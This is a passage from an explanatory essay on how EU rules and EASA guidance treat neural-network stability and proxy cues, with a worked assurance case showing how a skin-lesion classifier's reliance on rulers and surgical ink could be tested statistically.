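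Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The EU will add similar requirements to the existing safety rules for those. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to measure a model's stability under disturbances representative of its operating conditions. Camera blur from vibration would count, but a change someone had calculated pixel by pixel would normally fall under information security. An image network could therefore be unstable in Bastounis and colleagues' sense and still pass EASA's stability test.

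If developers had no way of making stable networks, even a modest legal requirement might amount to a ban. Bastounis and colleagues prove, only for certain standard training problems, that there are near-best networks that no algorithm can compute with a probability above one half. But progress on RobustBench shows that training can make image classifiers considerably more stable.

Their warning was reasonable given the 2021 outline, but it doesn't accurately describe the law in late 2026. It comes closest in aviation, where a developer who wanted a neural network to perform a highly critical function would struggle to get approval, though instability would be only one of the reasons.

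The Act does even less to prevent false structures that are stable, such as a reliance on rulers. Article 10 might help, because it requires developers to use representative data and examine them for possible biases. Developers must also document the general logic of the system and its main design choices. But neither requirement obliges them to show which cues a network has learned.

### An assurance case for a skin-lesion classifier

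Most of these rules allow evidence about proxies but do not require it. An assurance case shows where such evidence would go and how it could change the decision. Ward and Habli laid some of the groundwork in 2020 with a template for arguing that a machine-learning system is interpretable enough, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists that template among its sources.

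Suppose a company wants to sell a melanoma classifier to skin clinics. A nurse photographs each mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. If the classifier flags the mole, a dermatologist examines it, and if not, the patient goes home. The company claims that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of melanomas in adults when clinics use either of two named dermatoscopes. (It would need a similar argument about false alarms.)

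The company tests the classifier on 600 melanomas from six clinics that supplied no training images. The classifier misses 12, or 2%. The usual calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3.3%, so the claim appears to hold.

That calculation treats the 600 melanomas as a random sample from all the clinics that might buy the product, but they come from only six. If the classifier did well in all six, the company can be 95% confident only that it would do badly in fewer than 39% of similar clinics. Adding more images from the same six would not lower that figure.

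Next, the company audits its training data for proxies and finds that rulers are more common beside melanomas. All 600 melanomas in the test had rulers too, so the test could not show whether the classifier needs a ruler to detect a melanoma. The company therefore asks nurses to photograph suspicious moles twice before removal, with and without a ruler. Among the moles that turn out to be melanomas, the classifier flags 150 in the photographs with a ruler, and it misses three of those 150 in the photographs without one.

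Three in 150 is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. At clinics that don't use rulers, the classifier would therefore miss an estimated 4% of melanomas, and possibly more than 8%. The company can no longer support its claim for those clinics, although the original test result has not changed.

One option is to require every clinic to use a ruler on every mole. That would preserve the cue for melanomas but might also cause many false alarms. It would be better to add rulers at random to the training images, retrain the network, and test it on fresh images. Suppose the new network also misses 12 of 600 melanomas with rulers, and removing the ruler doesn't change its result for any of 300 other melanomas. The effect of rulers is then probably below 1%. That brings the total to about 4.3%, which is within the claim's limit. Collecting this evidence would take a lot of work, because if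 one suspicious mole in ten is a melanoma, nurses would have to photograph about 3,000 moles twice to get 300 melanomas.

The company could test surgical ink, which misled Winkler's network, in the same way. The table shows the main steps in the finished case.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier works at other clinics | Results from six outside clinics | Other clinics have similar patients and habits |
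| Rulers and ink don't affect it much | Paired photographs | Clinics use similar rulers and pens |
| No other recorded attribute acts as a proxy | Audit of the training data, with tests of anything suspicious | The records include the attributes that matter |
| No unsuspected cue acts as a proxy | A search through the network's internal concepts | The search finds the cue, and someone recognises it as a proxy |
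| Staff will notice if a cue stops working | Regular checks on a sample of cleared moles | The failure shows up before it harms many patients |

Checks on cleared moles are easy to overlook. When the classifier flags a mole, a dermatologist examines it and may send it to a laboratory, so the company soon learns about false alarms. But if the classifier clears a melanoma, it may be months before anyone finds out. Suppose a proxy has stopped working and one cleared mole in 200 is now a melanoma. A dermatologist would have to re-examine about 600 cleared moles to have a 95% chance of seeing even one melanoma.

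The assumption about unsuspected cues is the hardest to support, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept it. Accepting it would be reasonable if a dermatologist examined every patient anyway, but here the patients whose moles the classifier clears go home without seeing one. The regulator might therefore ask for results from more clinics, where an unknown proxy would have more chances to fail. Good results from 29 clinics instead of six would reduce the share of clinics where the classifier might do badly from 39% to about 10%.
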